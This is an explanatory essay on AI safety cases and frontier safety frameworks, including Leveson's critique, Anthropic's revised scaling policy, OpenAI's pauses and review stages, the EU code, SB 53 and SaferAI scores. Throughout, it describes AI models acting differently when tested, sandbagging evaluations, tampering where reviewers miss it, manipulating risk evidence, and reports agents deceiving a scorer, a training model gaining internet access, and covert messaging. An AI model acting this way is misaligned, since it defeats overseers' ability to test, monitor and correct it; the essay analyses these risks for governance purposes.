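4. The number of acts of tampering that get past the reviewers should therefore average at most 60,000 × 1/1,000 × 0.05 = 3.

Three would be too many if one of them could hide a dangerous fault in the next model. With 90,000 clean trials, the figure in step 4 would fall to 0.1. The developer might manage that many, since computers can run the trials automatically.

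Step 2 has a more serious weakness, because the model may have behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. In that case, another 87,000 trials would add little evidence. A nuclear engineer can put more trust in a pump's test record, because being observed doesn't change how a pump runs.

The calculation in step 4 also assumes that the reviewers would catch the model's tampering as often as they catch flaws planted by their colleagues. A capable model might tamper only where the reviewers were unlikely to notice. The developer could test this by instructing the model to hide flaws as well as it can, but the model might deliberately do badly in that test so that it could still tamper later.

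Unlike a power station, an AI system could manipulate the evidence used in a risk assessment. Anthropic expects that models may eventually do much of the research on which a company bases its risk assessments, and it recommends then considering the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

### Leveson's objection

Leveson, the advocate of system safety, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and pay less attention to signs of danger. Her own method starts from the possible losses instead.

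In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had been flying for more than 30 years.

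Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having people who knew the aircraft write them. He also suggested renaming them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. The assurance specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby later recommended that writers record every serious doubt about a safety case and show how they dealt with each. For AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a regulator consider a case that a model is dangerous alongside the developer's case that it is safe.

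Another reply is that a written argument makes bias easier to find. In the coding agent example, a critic can point to step 2 and ask why the trials should predict real behaviour. It would be much harder to challenge a developer who said only that the model had passed extensive testing.

These replies are good, but most of them depend on a critic who is independent, can see the evidence and has the power to stop the project. A British nuclear operator needs its regulator's permission for important steps. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve risk reports, and at OpenAI, leaders can overrule their safety advisers. Leveson's objection is therefore currently more serious for AI than for nuclear power.

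### Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with one that separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

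Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue with weak safeguards, those others set the pace of development, and the careful developer can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic thinks this could make the world less safe. It says the situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on how much good the careful developer does by continuing. Suppose its models add a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and a careless rival's add 4%. The total is just under 5%. If the careful developer pauses and the rival's risk stays the same, the total falls to 4%. The pause would increase the total only if it raised the rival's risk above about 5%. This could happen if the rival never received safety techniques that the careful developer would have invented and shared, but a company with a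 lot to gain from continuing is poorly placed to judge whether it would.

Anthropic's remaining commitments to pause depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. It has made no equivalent commitment for a close race against careless rivals, the situation that worries it most. In April, Anthropic added that it might still pause in other cases.

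In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. If a report relies heavily on the argument that others would create the danger anyway, the company's board and a separate trust must approve it. The report must also describe how competitors compare and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. Outside review is required only when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information. These rules make the company's reasoning easier to criticise, but they aren't an adequate substitute for a promise to stop.

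### The November statement and the posts that followed

On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public, a broad coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed the statement. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the signatories included winners of the Nobel and Turing prizes, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development.

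The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The February policy did weaken the pledge to pause, but Anthropic announced the rewrite publicly and lists the changes in the policy, so "quietly" seems unfair. The statement's introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but objects that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. Someone could accept that objection and still think Anthropic's models are no more dangerous than its competitors'.

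Anthropic's policy already included its main defence against the charge of racing, that stopping unilaterally could make matters worse. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a new limit. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes him as promising that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. This would give people some time to study the model before it is used to build the next one.

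How much a 14-day wait slows development depends on how long each new model takes. If a model took 90 days, the wait would lengthen the cycle by about 16%. If AI had cut the work to 14 days, the wait would double the cycle. Amodei acknowledged that two weeks is short. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, on how much smarter than people AI should become. That limit could change as safety techniques improve. According to Reece, Amodei is more concerned with speed, while Altman and Brockman focus on the level AI reaches.

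### OpenAI's pauses and review stages

OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed this to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was moving resources to safety.

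The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. A model in training had gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped to find out why and to strengthen its controls. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for safety reasons without every competitor doing the same. But they were short, so they provide little evidence about whether a company would accept a delay long enough to lose its competitive position.

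On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model moves to the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
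| Research | Training and tests in isolated systems | Containment and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Ordinary work, with access to company code and messages | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Use by the public and by other organisations | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm during research, because a model at that stage hasn't finished its safety training or passed its final reviews. Research can also involve larger groups of agents than customers get, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI used to work on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. During training, models also take huge numbers of actions that nobody examines individually.

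The stages correct a weakness in the usual design of these frameworks, which focused on the decision to release a model. That focus was reasonable when the main danger was misuse, because criminals can't easily misuse a model before they have access to it. But a model that causes harm on its own can do so as soon as it has tools. OpenAI therefore describes the move from research to use by staff as a major change in risk, even though no one outside the company has access to the model yet.

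OpenAI has also invited outside critics to examine its models and safeguards on its premises. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Much of the programme's value as an answer to Leveson will depend on what the assessors can see and publish.

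### What the EU code and California's SB 53 require

GovAI observes that voluntary frameworks like these became the basis for laws in Europe, California and New York. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply with these duties, which apply whether or not they sign it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

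A developer that signs this chapter commits to write a framework, identify and analyse the risks of its models, and decide whether those risks are acceptable according to criteria it set beforehand. It must reduce any unacceptable risks before going ahead. It sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release, and normally must bring in independent evaluators. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The first two come mainly from misuse, while loss of control arises from the model itself.

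The chapter's security rules also call for developers to protect weights from insiders as well as outside attackers. The rules extend the established security category of insiders to AI by including models that copy or sabotage their own weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a risk framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Before releasing a new model, these developers must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

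| | EU code's safety and security chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether a risk is acceptable | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

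Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would qualify only under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The agents at OpenAI directed most of their deception at a scorer, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the break-in qualifies.

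SB 53 makes developers follow the frameworks they publish, which also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment. Developers have also begun to write separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover the EU code and SB 53. The document acknowledges that the company's main framework, the Preparedness Framework, may define catastrophic risk differently. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the new definition starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in separate documents, so the law may not cover some of the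 promises in its better-known policy.

### How the frameworks score

In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the most detailed attempt to compare these documents with risk management in older industries. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas: finding risks, analysing them and deciding how much to accept, reducing them, and governance.

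The totals ranged from 8% to 35%. In SaferAI's ratings from July of that year, Anthropic had 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still reach only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect gaps shared by all the companies. Almost all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a capability level at which the company would pause development, and a systematic search for unidentified risks.

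The first of these is hard to meet while most AI risks remain so hard to estimate. The other two are easier, because a company can say what would make it stop and can pay people to look for unfamiliar dangers. One such danger, which OpenAI had not anticipated in its framework, was the agents' use of a software service as a message board.

These scores are for the 2025 versions. Anthropic's new policy would probably lose points for its weaker commitment to pause and gain some for its risk reports. SaferAI scored companies' written policies, not their conduct, so a company that left a promise to pause in its policy without intending to honour it would score better than one that openly withdrew the promise.

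The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, also considers companies' conduct. It has independent experts grade companies on matters such as their testing, treatment of whistleblowers and the harm their current products cause. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. None of the eight companies got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people.
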